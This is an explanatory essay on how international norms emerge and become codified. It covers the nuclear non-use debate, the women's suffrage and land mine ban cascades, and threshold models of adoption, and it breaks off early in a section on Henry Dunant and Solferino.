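# How international norms emerge, and when unwritten restraint becomes written law

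## What a norm is, and the difference between tacit, declared and codified norms

International norms are shared standards of behaviour for states. States follow many rules even though they have no government above them. Some are written in treaties, and others appear only in speeches, resolutions and joint statements. A few, including some that bear on war between great powers, appear in no agreed text, and governments infer them from what other governments do and complain about. Political scientists study all of these rules as norms, while international lawyers study the ones that count as law.

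In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) reported general agreement that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Identity here means the kind of actor, such as a democracy or a nuclear power. A community judges what is "appropriate", so a breach draws disapproval or at least calls for an excuse. A norm need not be good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that racial superiority and imperial rule also rested on norms, because enough people once thought them right.

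### Habits, conventions and standoffs

Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, argues that a norm requires a sense of "oughtness", a specified actor and a specified action, all shared within some society. A belief or practice that lacks one of these is not a norm. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody reproaches those who don't, so morning coffee is a habit. That nobody should have to live on the streets is a widely held moral principle, but it assigns the duty to no one, so no one can violate it. Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from acts that go beyond duty, such as giving to charity, where people praise the donor but do not shame the neighbour who gave nothing. Likewise, a government is not observing a norm if it holds back out of generosity and its rivals would think no worse of it if it stopped.

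The word "convention" is confusing because scholars use it in two senses. The sociologist Max Weber, whom Jurkovich cites, used it to mean a rule that people generally disapprove of breaking, which is a norm. In game theory, a convention is a solution to a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. Each driver follows it because the others do, and need not think that side morally better. A coordination rule can become a norm once people who rely on it start to resent those who break it. Finnemore and Sikkink refer to the economist Robert Sugden for an account of how this happens.

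An equilibrium, also a term from game theory, is a situation in which no party gains by changing its conduct while the others keep to theirs. Two enemies are in equilibrium if each holds fire only because the other would shoot back. Neither has to think that shooting is wrong, and a state that found a way to disarm its enemy would have no reason left to hold back. A government may also keep to a norm purely to avoid disapproval, which blurs the contrast between a norm and an equilibrium. They still differ because bystanders and allies disapprove only if they hold the standard, whereas a victim retaliates whether or not anyone thinks the attack improper.

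### How to detect a norm

Beliefs about what is proper cannot be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. In their example, the United States kept landmines in South Korea while a norm against such mines was forming, and explained why it felt compelled to do so. Without the norm, they argue, it would have had nothing to explain. The example also shows why they distinguish a norm from the conduct it concerns, since the United States gave evidence of the standard while departing from it. Scholars who inferred norms from conduct would also be arguing in a circle if they then used norms to explain conduct.

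Jurkovich thinks that only the response to a violation, meaning shaming or some other social penalty, proves that a norm exists, and that justification does not. In April 2017 the UN announced that 41 donors, mostly states, had pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. Governments described such gifts as the responsible thing to do, but she doubts that a state that failed to pay would have been penalized.

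Her objection applies to governments that explain their good deeds. It applies less to the Korean mines, where a government was excusing a departure, because people seldom make excuses unless they expect reproach. Her test is also hard to apply to an unwritten restraint that nobody has yet broken, because there is no response to observe. The only evidence in such cases may be excuses and the arguments officials have in private before they decide.

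### From tacit restraint to treaty

The least formal kind of norm is a tacit norm, which states observe and expect of each other without having set it out in an agreed text. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly respected each other's spheres of influence. Treaties expressed part of that arrangement, but *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes it as largely tacit, imprecise and almost without institutions to oversee it.

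States can go a little further by each announcing what they will do, without a joint text. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin both announced deep cuts in strategic nuclear weapons before signing a treaty on the cuts in May 2002. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) quotes a White House fact sheet that described the treaty as codifying the announced reductions. Such parallel statements let each side see what the other has promised, and either side can withdraw its own.

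A political commitment is a joint text that the parties do not intend as law. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the closing document of a conference on security and cooperation in Europe. The parties specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. According to Abbott and colleagues, a state that thinks another has broken such a commitment may protest, argue about what is right and take political countermeasures, but it has no legal claim. Separate announcements and joint political texts both produce declared norms, which states have put into words without making them binding.

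Customary international law binds states even though it is unwritten, so a norm can become law without being codified. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, calls it "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law" in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. Anyone who claims that a customary rule exists must show, with separate evidence for each, that states follow a general and consistent practice and that they do so from a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

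The Commission's conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), have a good deal of bearing on unwritten restraint:

- Inaction can count as practice, and no minimum duration applies.
- Silence in the face of a practice can count as acceptance, if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.
- A customary rule can hold among a few states only.
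- Mere usage or habit is not enough, and a resolution of an international organisation cannot by itself create a rule.
- A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming stays outside it for as long as it keeps objecting.

If two rivals leave each other's satellites alone for thirty years, they have a practice, but it is a customary rule only if they hold back because they believe the law requires it. A government that never explains its restraint leaves little evidence of that belief.

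Codification means writing a norm into a treaty, which is binding. The treaty may restate a custom that already exists, complete one that was still forming, or start a practice that later becomes custom. Abbott and colleagues observe that once the rule is law, states can no longer legitimately discuss the matter purely in terms of interest or power, and have to argue about the text, its purpose and its exceptions.

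A codified rule may lack a norm behind it. The United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet Jurkovich cites a 2016 Reuters poll in which 63 percent of Americans said torture was "often" or "sometimes" justified and 15 percent said it was never justified. The poll covers one country's public, and governments may well hold a norm that this public does not. Still, ratification alone cannot prove that a norm exists or show who holds it.

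### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues measure what they call legalization along three dimensions, which describe a text in more detail than the labels "binding" and "non-binding". *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds states, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to their conduct under it. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rule defines what states must, may or must not do. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

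The three vary independently, as a selection from the classification by Abbott and colleagues makes plain:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
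| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN environmental programme of 1992 | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| Spheres of influence | Low | Low | Low |

The Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise but not legally binding. The ozone convention was legally binding, but most of its substantive commitments were general or merely exhortations. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, and gives almost no authority to any third party.

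Precision matters more in international rules than in domestic ones. Domestic courts can give a vague standard such as "due care" a definite meaning over time, but in most areas of world politics the states subject to a vague rule interpret it themselves. However, a precise rule does not always constrain behavior more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them down, but an instruction to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

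Scholars disagree about whether obligation comes in degrees. Abbott and colleagues think it does, and they point to the exit clauses that negotiators put in binding texts. The test ban treaty, for example, lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Raustiala argues that an agreement is either legally binding or not, and that only its substance and monitoring arrangements vary by degree. Whichever view is right, the exit clause matters to a government deciding how much to rely on a rival's promise.

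None of the three dimensions measures whether states comply. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it. They also do not assume that more legalization is better.

### Nuclear non-use as a hard case

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Military leaders had expected otherwise. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could obtain them. The dispute is over why no state has used them since 1945.

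In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) describes a nuclear taboo, by which she means the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, rather than non-use itself. She defines a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition that protects a society from a danger and draws a clear line, so the nuclear taboo covers every nuclear weapon, however small. She finds evidence of it in how people talk about the weapons, in the institutions and agreements that restrict them, and in changes in military policy. Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, object that such a taboo is hard to distinguish from prudence. Tannenwald replies that the United States opposed the taboo while it was forming, that a worldwide protest movement and the non-nuclear states pushed for it, and that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers set in only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had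 appeared.

Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, accepts much of this history but rejects the label "taboo". He argues that taboos forbid even discussing a violation, whereas nuclear states keep plans for using nuclear weapons and have considered using them in many crises. He describes the restraint as a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. States deter themselves because they fear that the weapons' horrendous effects would damage the reputation of any user. Such a tradition can give way under enough material or political pressure. Paul agrees with Tannenwald that deterrence alone does not fully explain this restraint, because nuclear states have also held back against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

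Legally, the restraint falls short of a general ban. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly proclaimed nuclear use illegal, but the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against those resolutions. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Under the Commission's test, there is ample practice but too little acceptance as law from the states whose restraint matters most. A later treaty bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The nuclear powers have stated parts of the norm in political declarations, for instance that they will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-use is therefore partly tacit, partly declared and, to a limited extent, codified.

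To tell a taboo from a tradition of prudence, researchers need situations in which the two should lead to different conduct. One is a war against an enemy that cannot retaliate. Records of private deliberation are valuable here because they can show whether officials never mentioned the nuclear option, rejected it as wrong, or weighed the harm to their own interests. *The Nuclear Taboo*, an earlier article by Tannenwald, examined four cases of American decision-making for the influence of the taboo. A second situation is a change in the weapons. A small, accurate warhead that could destroy a military target with few civilian deaths would weaken prudential objections to nuclear use, but not a taboo.

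Survey experiments address the same question by varying the military usefulness of nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested American attitudes and found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, driven largely by considerations of military utility. This finding gives little support for a taboo among the public. It is weaker evidence about presidents and generals, who decide under real responsibility and on whose beliefs Tannenwald's American cases depend.

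The most telling evidence would be how others reacted to a first use of nuclear weapons, but no state has used them since 1945. American planners long assumed that the reaction would be harsh. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that more people abroad than at home, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt the justice of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, cast some doubt on that assumption. Respondents were no less supportive when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when their own government did, and between 37 and 54 percent approved of use by foreign countries. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, and people might answer differently after seeing pictures of a real city that had been attacked. But the finding is awkward for both Paul and Tannenwald,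 because his reputation costs and her taboo both depend on foreign disapproval.

On balance, nuclear non-use qualifies as a norm under Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. American lawyers have repeatedly defended nuclear use as legal if it is defensive, which a government would hardly need to do if it thought such use required no justification, just as with the mines in Korea. Calling non-use a taboo means claiming that leaders take the prohibition for granted. This is internalization, the last stage in the life of a norm, after it emerges and spreads rapidly. The war plans are evidence against that claim. Paul's tradition is a norm if a state that used nuclear weapons would lose reputation because other states thought it had done wrong, but not if they would merely fear it more, which is prudence.

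When does restraint that no treaty requires become a norm that states expect of one another, and what leads them to write it down? Does writing it down strengthen the norm, or fix it in terms that no longer fit when conditions change?

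## The life cycle of a norm: emergence, cascade and internalization

Finnemore and Sikkink proposed a three-stage model to explain how a standard that a few people hold becomes one that nearly every state observes. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Once enough governments have done so, the norm passes a tipping point and enters the second stage, cascade, in which more governments adopt it quickly, mainly because others have. In the last stage, internalization, hardly anyone asks whether to comply. Scholars have long argued over whether states follow norms by choice or out of habit, and Finnemore and Sikkink think the answer often depends on which stage the norm has reached.

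### Emergence

Norm entrepreneurs, who may be people or groups, start the process by working to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain these entrepreneurs' motives without empathy, altruism or commitment to an ideal. Many entrepreneurs also believe they are serving interests that others have not yet recognised. Suffragists, for example, had to convince most women that the vote was worth having.

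Norm entrepreneurs always argue against norms that already exist. The founders of the Red Cross had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work through and governments to take up the cause. A body like the World Bank has leverage over poor states, but campaigners can rarely coerce powerful ones, so at this stage they rely mainly on persuasion.

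Before the tipping point, states usually build the norm into international law, the rules of multilateral organisations or their own foreign policies. Finnemore and Sikkink call this step institutionalization, which is broader than codification. Institutionalization clarifies what the norm is and what counts as breaking it, which governments often dispute, and sets out how they can coordinate disapproval and sanctions. After the Gulf War, existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states agree on near-universal sanctions against Iraq and on intrusive inspections.

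Finnemore and Sikkink hold that most norms, though not all, need this step to tip. Women's suffrage began to cascade around 1930 without any worldwide rule to support it. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, the Inter-American Commission of Women, was founded only in 1928 and covered one region, and suffrage spread in much the same way in other regions.

The suffrage exception is good evidence that a norm can spread without an international text, though it is poor evidence that a norm of military restraint can. A government can give women the vote whatever its neighbours do, and nobody needs a treaty to see whether it has. Military restraint differs on both counts, because each side wants to know exactly what the other has given up.

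### Cascade

After the tipping point, states adopt the norm even where no domestic movement demands it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this "socialization". They find "contagion", the term some scholars use, too passive, because governments, international organisations and campaign networks actively press the holdouts. Governments praise states that conform and censure those that don't, and sometimes add sanctions or rewards. Organisations watch for violations and publicise them. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach their soldiers the new rules of war, and it collected and published reports of breaches.

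Governments give in to this pressure partly for legitimacy. A state that others label a rogue loses trust and credibility abroad. It may also lose support at home, since citizens judge their government partly by what other countries do and by what foreigners think of it. Governments also want to conform, to show that they belong, and leaders want esteem from others and from themselves.

The evidence on conformity and esteem comes mostly from psychology. In some experiments, people make plainly false statements rather than disagree with their group. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalizing from individuals to states is difficult, but they point out that campaigners often aim their criticism at individual leaders, and some research on human rights suggests that leaders have changed policy to repair their image.

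If these are the motives, states insecure about their standing should adopt new norms most eagerly. Amy Gurowitz, whose work Finnemore and Sikkink cite, argued that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less sure of its role as a political leader. By the same reasoning, the most powerful and self-assured states should be the slowest to respond.

### Internalization

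An internalized norm is powerful because nobody questions it, which also makes it hard to study. Few people now debate whether women should vote, or whether medical personnel should have immunity in war. As an example from their own field, Finnemore and Sikkink note that *International Organization*, the journal that printed their article, published only one article on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suspect that scholars never thought of submitting such work, because it did not seem to belong to the subject. They do not suppose that the editors consciously rejected it.

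Law and the professions help norms become internalised. Training gives doctors, soldiers, lawyers and economists values as well as technical knowledge. As ministries and international organisations hire more professionals, their policies should increasingly reflect those values. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Anne-Marie Burley's finding that lawyers' professional norms were crucial to the political order that states built after the Second World War.

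Habit is the other mechanism. People from different countries who often work together on technical tasks may come to trust each other, and trust can change what they regard as proper. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that confidence-building measures between states may work this way. Of the mechanisms in the model, habit suits tacit norms best, since it can form without a campaign, a text or any intention to create a norm. But it is thinly supported, as Finnemore and Sikkink say only that habit "may be" a powerful mechanism and that political scientists had not yet connected it to theories of norms.

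### Women's suffrage

The main evidence for a tipping point is the spread of votes for women. Finnemore and Sikkink count from 1848, the year of the women's rights conference at Seneca Falls, New York. By 1930 twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. The pace rose from about one country every four years to more than two a year.

Finnemore and Sikkink took these figures from Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), whose *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* analysed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. As the century went on, the adoption of women's suffrage depended less on national politics and organisations and more on international links. On Finnemore and Sikkink's reading, no country adopted women's suffrage before 1930 without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Some later adopters faced no such pressure. New Zealand,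 Australia and Finland were the pioneers, and the United States and Britain lagged ten to twenty years behind, so no dominant power set the example.

Conquerors or colonial powers did impose women's suffrage in 28 percent of the countries that have adopted it, according to Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020). In another 44 percent, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Teele argues that politicians in these countries acted when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for their party.

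Neither route fits a cascade that governments join to win approval abroad. An occupying power that dictates a constitution is coercing a government rather than socializing it, and a party in search of votes is responding to domestic incentives. But Teele's percentages cover the whole history of suffrage, so they do not show how many of the 48 adoptions after 1930 took each route. She also agrees that an international democratic consensus had considerable influence after the Second World War. Since 1950, every new constitution that gives men the vote has given it to women on the same terms, roughly as one would expect of an internalized norm.

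Teele counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, not twenty. The two counts may use different lists of countries, since her early adopters include several that the Soviet Union absorbed. She found that adoption in Europe and North America sped up in the 1910s and again around the end of the Second World War, while in Latin America, East Asia and the Pacific it took off in the 1940s. This looks more like separate regional waves, two of them around world wars, than a single cascade that began when one group of states reached a critical size.

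Another problem with the figure of 48 is that it probably includes some new states. If twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, there were about sixty states then, but the twenty and the 48 later adopters add up to 68. The new states were writing their first constitutions, which is easier than changing an old one, and their arrival raised the rate of adoption without any established government changing its position.

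### The land mine ban to December 1997

The norm against land mines, Finnemore and Sikkink's other example, spread much faster. In October 1996 Canada called on states to negotiate a treaty banning anti-personnel land mines. According to *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, Austria circulated a draft by November, and a core group of ten governments promoted the idea through regional meetings. Finnemore and Sikkink report that 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997. According to the convention's anniversary account (2017), support grew from about fifty governments to over a hundred before negotiators adopted the treaty in Oslo in September 1997.

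Finnemore and Sikkink then mistakenly write that "124 states ratified the Ottawa land mine treaty in December 1997". Those states signed the treaty, and only three of them ratified it that month. *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that a signatory becomes a party only after it formally consents to be bound, which generally requires action by its parliament.

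Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 121 states as signing on 3 and 4 December 1997 and two more by the end of the month. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified on the first day. The treaty reached 124 parties in May 2002. The UN's own register, *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, gives the same dates, although UNODA counts 122 states that signed in Ottawa.

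So the cascade of 1997 was one of declared support, and legal commitments took more than four years to match it. This barely weakens Finnemore and Sikkink's argument, which is about how a norm spreads, since twice as many governments signed in December as had backed a ban in May. But signing is easier for a government than ratifying, so a count of signatures can make support look firmer than it is.

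The diplomatic calendar might also explain part of the jump. Governments held a follow-up conference in Belgium in June, negotiated in Oslo in September and attended a signing ceremony in December. Even governments that had intended to join from the start could not sign before that ceremony, so the deadline may have contributed as much to the rush as pressure from the growing number of supporters. Separating the two effects would require knowing why governments that were still undecided in May later decided to join.

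The case also makes it harder to say whether institutionalization comes before a cascade. A full draft existed half a year before the supposed tipping point, but the treaty bound no state until March 1999. Perhaps a draft is enough institutionalization, since governments can see from it what the norm would forbid, and that is one of the two things Finnemore and Sikkink think written rules contribute.

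### Why adoption tips

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had good statistical evidence of tipping but no theory of why it happens and no way to predict where or when it would. A model from sociology fills part of this gap. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each option. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs.

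In a hypothetical group of ten states deciding whether to adopt a norm, the first has a threshold of 0, so it adopts regardless of what the others do. The second has a threshold of 1, the third a threshold of 2, and so on up to the tenth, with a threshold of 9. The first state's adoption brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and the process continues until all ten have adopted.

Suppose the second state's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the other nine are unchanged. The first state still adopts, but every other state is waiting for at least two adopters, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first group believed in the norm and the second did not. Granovetter, whose example was a crowd of 100 potential rioters, warned that it is risky to infer what individuals want from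 what the group does.

The same arithmetic can help a campaign. In the stalled group, an entrepreneur who persuades any one of the nine holdouts will bring in the other eight. Two adopters are enough for the states with a threshold of 2 to join, and each new adoption then meets the next state's threshold until all have joined.

A group may also have more than one stable outcome. If all ten states had a threshold of 3, none would adopt the norm first, so it would not spread. If campaigners persuaded three of them, the other seven would follow. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes this possibility of several stable outcomes as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on the same problem at about the same time as Granovetter.

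Granovetter's general rule is short. Let *F(x)* be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and let *r(t)* be the share that has acted by time *t*. The share that has acted one step later is

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the process stops when it reaches a share *r* for which *F(r) = r*.

He applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds cluster near 25, hardly anyone is willing to start, and the riot ends with about six people at most. As the thresholds spread out, more people have very low ones. When the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, passes about 12.2, the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100, even though the average is still 25. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological explanation for this jump, which comes purely from the way individual choices add up.

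He also let some people count for more than others. Suppose that 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out. But if this person has twenty friends in the crowd, fifteen of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, the rioters seem to make up 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. A government that watches its allies more closely than it watches other states would behave similarly, so a norm could spread through an alliance but not beyond it.

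Cascades are therefore hard to predict. Nobody can observe a government's threshold directly, and the government itself may not know it until it has to decide. In the example above, an error of one in a single threshold changed the forecast from ten adopters to one. A forecaster who knows roughly how governments feel can say that a norm might cascade, but can hardly say whether it will. A stalled norm also does not prove that most states oppose it. Granovetter thought his approach might be particularly useful where most people favour an action but nobody takes it. This might happen with a restraint that many governments would welcome but none wants to be first to announce.

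Granovetter's model does not explain how a norm comes to seem right, because it takes preferences as given. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, entrepreneurs set out to change preferences, and once enough states adopt a norm, governments change their view of what a proper state does. In Granovetter's model, the number of people who have already joined changes only what each person stands to gain or lose by joining, so a crowd can riot even if most of its members never come to share a belief about rioting. Both processes could produce the same adoption curve, so rapid spread alone does not show that states have accepted a standard. Researchers also need evidence of the justifications and reproaches that distinguish a norm from a convenient habit.

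### One-third of states, and the states that matter most

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about what makes up a critical mass. One is that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. As examples, they cite the 20 states that had women's suffrage in 1930 and the 60 that supported a land mine ban in May 1997.

The one-third rule is weaker than it sounds. "Rarely before" makes a third of states a rough minimum, and leaves open how many norms reached that level and spread no further. If Teele is right that more than thirty countries had equal suffrage by 1930, adoption passed one-third before the supposed tipping point, unless she also counts more states in total. Threshold theory gives no reason to expect a third either. In Granovetter's crowd with normally distributed thresholds, participation either stalls at about 6 percent or becomes nearly universal.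 The critical point depends on how the thresholds are distributed, which could differ for every norm.

In a footnote, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest another proxy for critical mass, the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. It works badly for their own example, the land mine treaty, which needed 40 ratifications, fewer than a quarter of all states, and received the fortieth in September 1998. By this measure, critical mass came nine months after the rush of signatures it should have set off. Negotiators also choose the number, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to how norms spread.

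The other hypothesis is about which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's aim would suffer without that state. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may have contributed to the cascade later that year. Both countries had also been essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention in Europe. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

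Finnemore and Sikkink add that a cascade needs some critical states but not all of them, because the land mine norm cascaded without the United States. China and Russia stayed out too. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reported that all three only observed the signing conference. The American representative said his country could sign if it found alternatives to its mines in Korea and to an anti-tank system that included anti-personnel devices.

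This allowance makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can say that unanimity was unnecessary if a norm cascades without a major military power, and that a critical state was missing if it fails to cascade. The case also shows that a norm can spread very widely without binding the governments whose conduct matters most. This was tolerable for land mines because many countries made or used them, and each one that stopped reduced the harm.

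### When only two or three states can do the forbidden thing

When only a few states can take an action, support for a norm against it from one-third of the world's governments is a poor guide to whether those few will refrain. Suppose that only two rivals can build a weapon and 150 other states declare that nobody should. The declaration has passed any numerical tipping point, but it makes the weapon no less likely to appear unless it influences the rivals. Both rivals are critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. Their model allows a norm to tip without every critical state, but that allowance does not help here, because one defector can defeat the norm's purpose. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons is in a similar position to the declaration, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

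With only two rivals, the threshold model also has no long chain of adopters in which momentum could build. If one rival has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 1, both hold back. If both have a threshold of 1, each would hold back once the other did, but neither will start unless someone gives it a reason to believe that the other will hold back. If either has decided never to hold back, nothing its rival does will change that.

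Granovetter noted that analysts can reduce a crowd to a two-person game only if all its members have the same preferences. He designed his own model for large groups whose members differ and act one after another. A two-person game is a more natural way to model two rivals, and the analysis then turns on what each expects the other to do. Two rivals can still form a norm, but they do so through bargaining, signals and experience of each other's conduct rather than through a cascade.

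The other states still have influence. They can praise and condemn, and they can make it harder for allies to cooperate with a state that breaks the norm. Tannenwald's account of how non-nuclear states helped to build the nuclear taboo is the best-known case for that influence. States that might later acquire the forbidden capability also matter, because a norm they have already adopted may keep them from trying.

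But the motives that drive a cascade are weaker between two superpowers. States conform to match their peers, and a superpower may recognise only its rival as a peer. Governments still care about legitimacy and esteem, though less if they believe their survival is at stake. The life cycle therefore applies mainly in its first and third stages, emergence and internalization. Norm entrepreneurs can try to persuade a small number of officials, and if restraint lasts long enough, each government's soldiers, scientists and lawyers may come to see it as normal. Either process could happen in one country and not the other.

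### Is the model circular, selective or one-way?

Wikisum's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, an archived set of study notes by anonymous graduate students, accuses Finnemore and Sikkink of circular reasoning. The two scholars wrote that slavery would have been impossible if people had not believed it appropriate, and the students objected that this uses slavery as evidence for the norm that led to it. On norms in general, Finnemore and Sikkink can answer by pointing to their test of justification.

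Finnemore and Sikkink's argument is weaker on the tipping point, where it risks being circular. If researchers identify the tipping point as the moment when adoption sped up, they will always find that adoption sped up after it. To avoid this, they need a measure that they can apply beforehand. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose two such measures, but the one-third rule rests on a couple of cases and the entry-into-force proxy gives the wrong date for land mines.

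Another question in the student notes is why domestic politics should matter less after the tipping point. A movement that has won at home can press its own government to lobby others, so domestic pressure could also drive the cascade. Teele's evidence on electoral competition gives this some support. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan found that national factors lost influence over the century, which counts against it, although their finding concerns only one norm.

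A second objection is that the model was built from norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink say they worked by induction from existing research, and scholars have mostly studied norms that spread. Finnemore and Sikkink do mention that many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, which never reached a tipping point. To explain the difference, they cite Margaret Keck and Sikkink's argument that norms spread best across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or secure legal equality.

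This is plausible, but it explains one failure after the event. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, rejected this kind of argument because chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal. He gave more weight to the fact that states had already prohibited poison. Other scholars in Finnemore and Sikkink's survey expect norms to spread if they are clear and specific, or if successful states hold them. To choose between these ideas, researchers would need a list of proposed norms, including those that failed, and a record of how far each one spread. Without this, nobody can say what share of norms that reach a third of states go on to cascade.

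Finnemore and Sikkink write that completing the life cycle is "not an inevitable process", although the word "cycle" and the diagram of three successive stages may suggest otherwise. They note that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that established norms become the standards against which new ones must compete. They are also wary of theories in which a norm's content decides its success, because such theories imply that history has a direction.

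Even so, they describe how a norm can fail before the tipping point in much more detail than how it can weaken afterwards. In 2025, five states that had joined the land mine treaty gave notice that they were leaving it, a step that the three stages do not account for. The model is more useful for examining the early life of a norm than for forecasting where the norm will end up. It helps identify who is persuading whom, what other governments are waiting for and whether anyone still argues about compliance.

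## Norm entrepreneurs and focal crises

Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation and a government willing to take up their cause. They also have to describe a familiar practice so that it looks wrong, and tie the proposed rule to one that people already accept. A war, an accident or a near-disaster can make all of this easier, and many histories of norms begin with one. It is hard to tell how much the shock contributes to a new norm and how much the campaign does.

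### Framing, platforms and sponsors

Scholars of social movements call the choice of description *framing*. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of campaigners against female genital mutilation, who won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", because the term linked it to male circumcision, which many people value. They won more support when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. The new language also attached their cause to established human rights norms, a technique known as *grafting*.

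Opponents of a proposed norm can use the same tools as its advocates. Labour and human rights activists once campaigned for global labour standards to help workers in poor countries. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, recounts that the campaign largely failed. Its opponents, mainly in the developing world, described the standards as a new form of protectionism that the North wanted to impose on the South.

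An organisation gives norm entrepreneurs information and access to journalists and officials, but its staff also influence which norms it promotes. Finnemore and Sikkink report that economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Ecologists who wanted to clean up the Mediterranean had more success, persuading governments to create new agencies for the task and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

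Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the land mine treaty and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. She argues that both norms first spread because some governments wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for it, rather than because campaigners shamed those that held back. In her view, opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped, because a middle-sized state can gain standing by leading where the great powers refuse to.

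### From Solferino to the first Geneva Convention

In June 1859 Henry Dunant, a businessman from Geneva, travelled to northern Italy to ask the French emperor, Napoleon III, to save his indebted company in Algeria. He reached Castiglione on 24 June, the day the French and their Piedmontese allies fought the Austrians at nearby Solferino. *Birth of an idea* (Bugnion, 2012) puts the losses at 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four veterinary surgeons for every 1,000 horses but only one doctor for every 1,000 men. The army took six days to clear some 10,000 wounded from the field, and later sent 169 tonnes of dressings back to France in unopened crates.

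Dunant nursed the wounded for three days and nights and urged local volunteers to treat both sides alike. He also asked the French to release captured Austrian doctors so they could help. The French agreed, although their surgeon-general had already taken similar steps.

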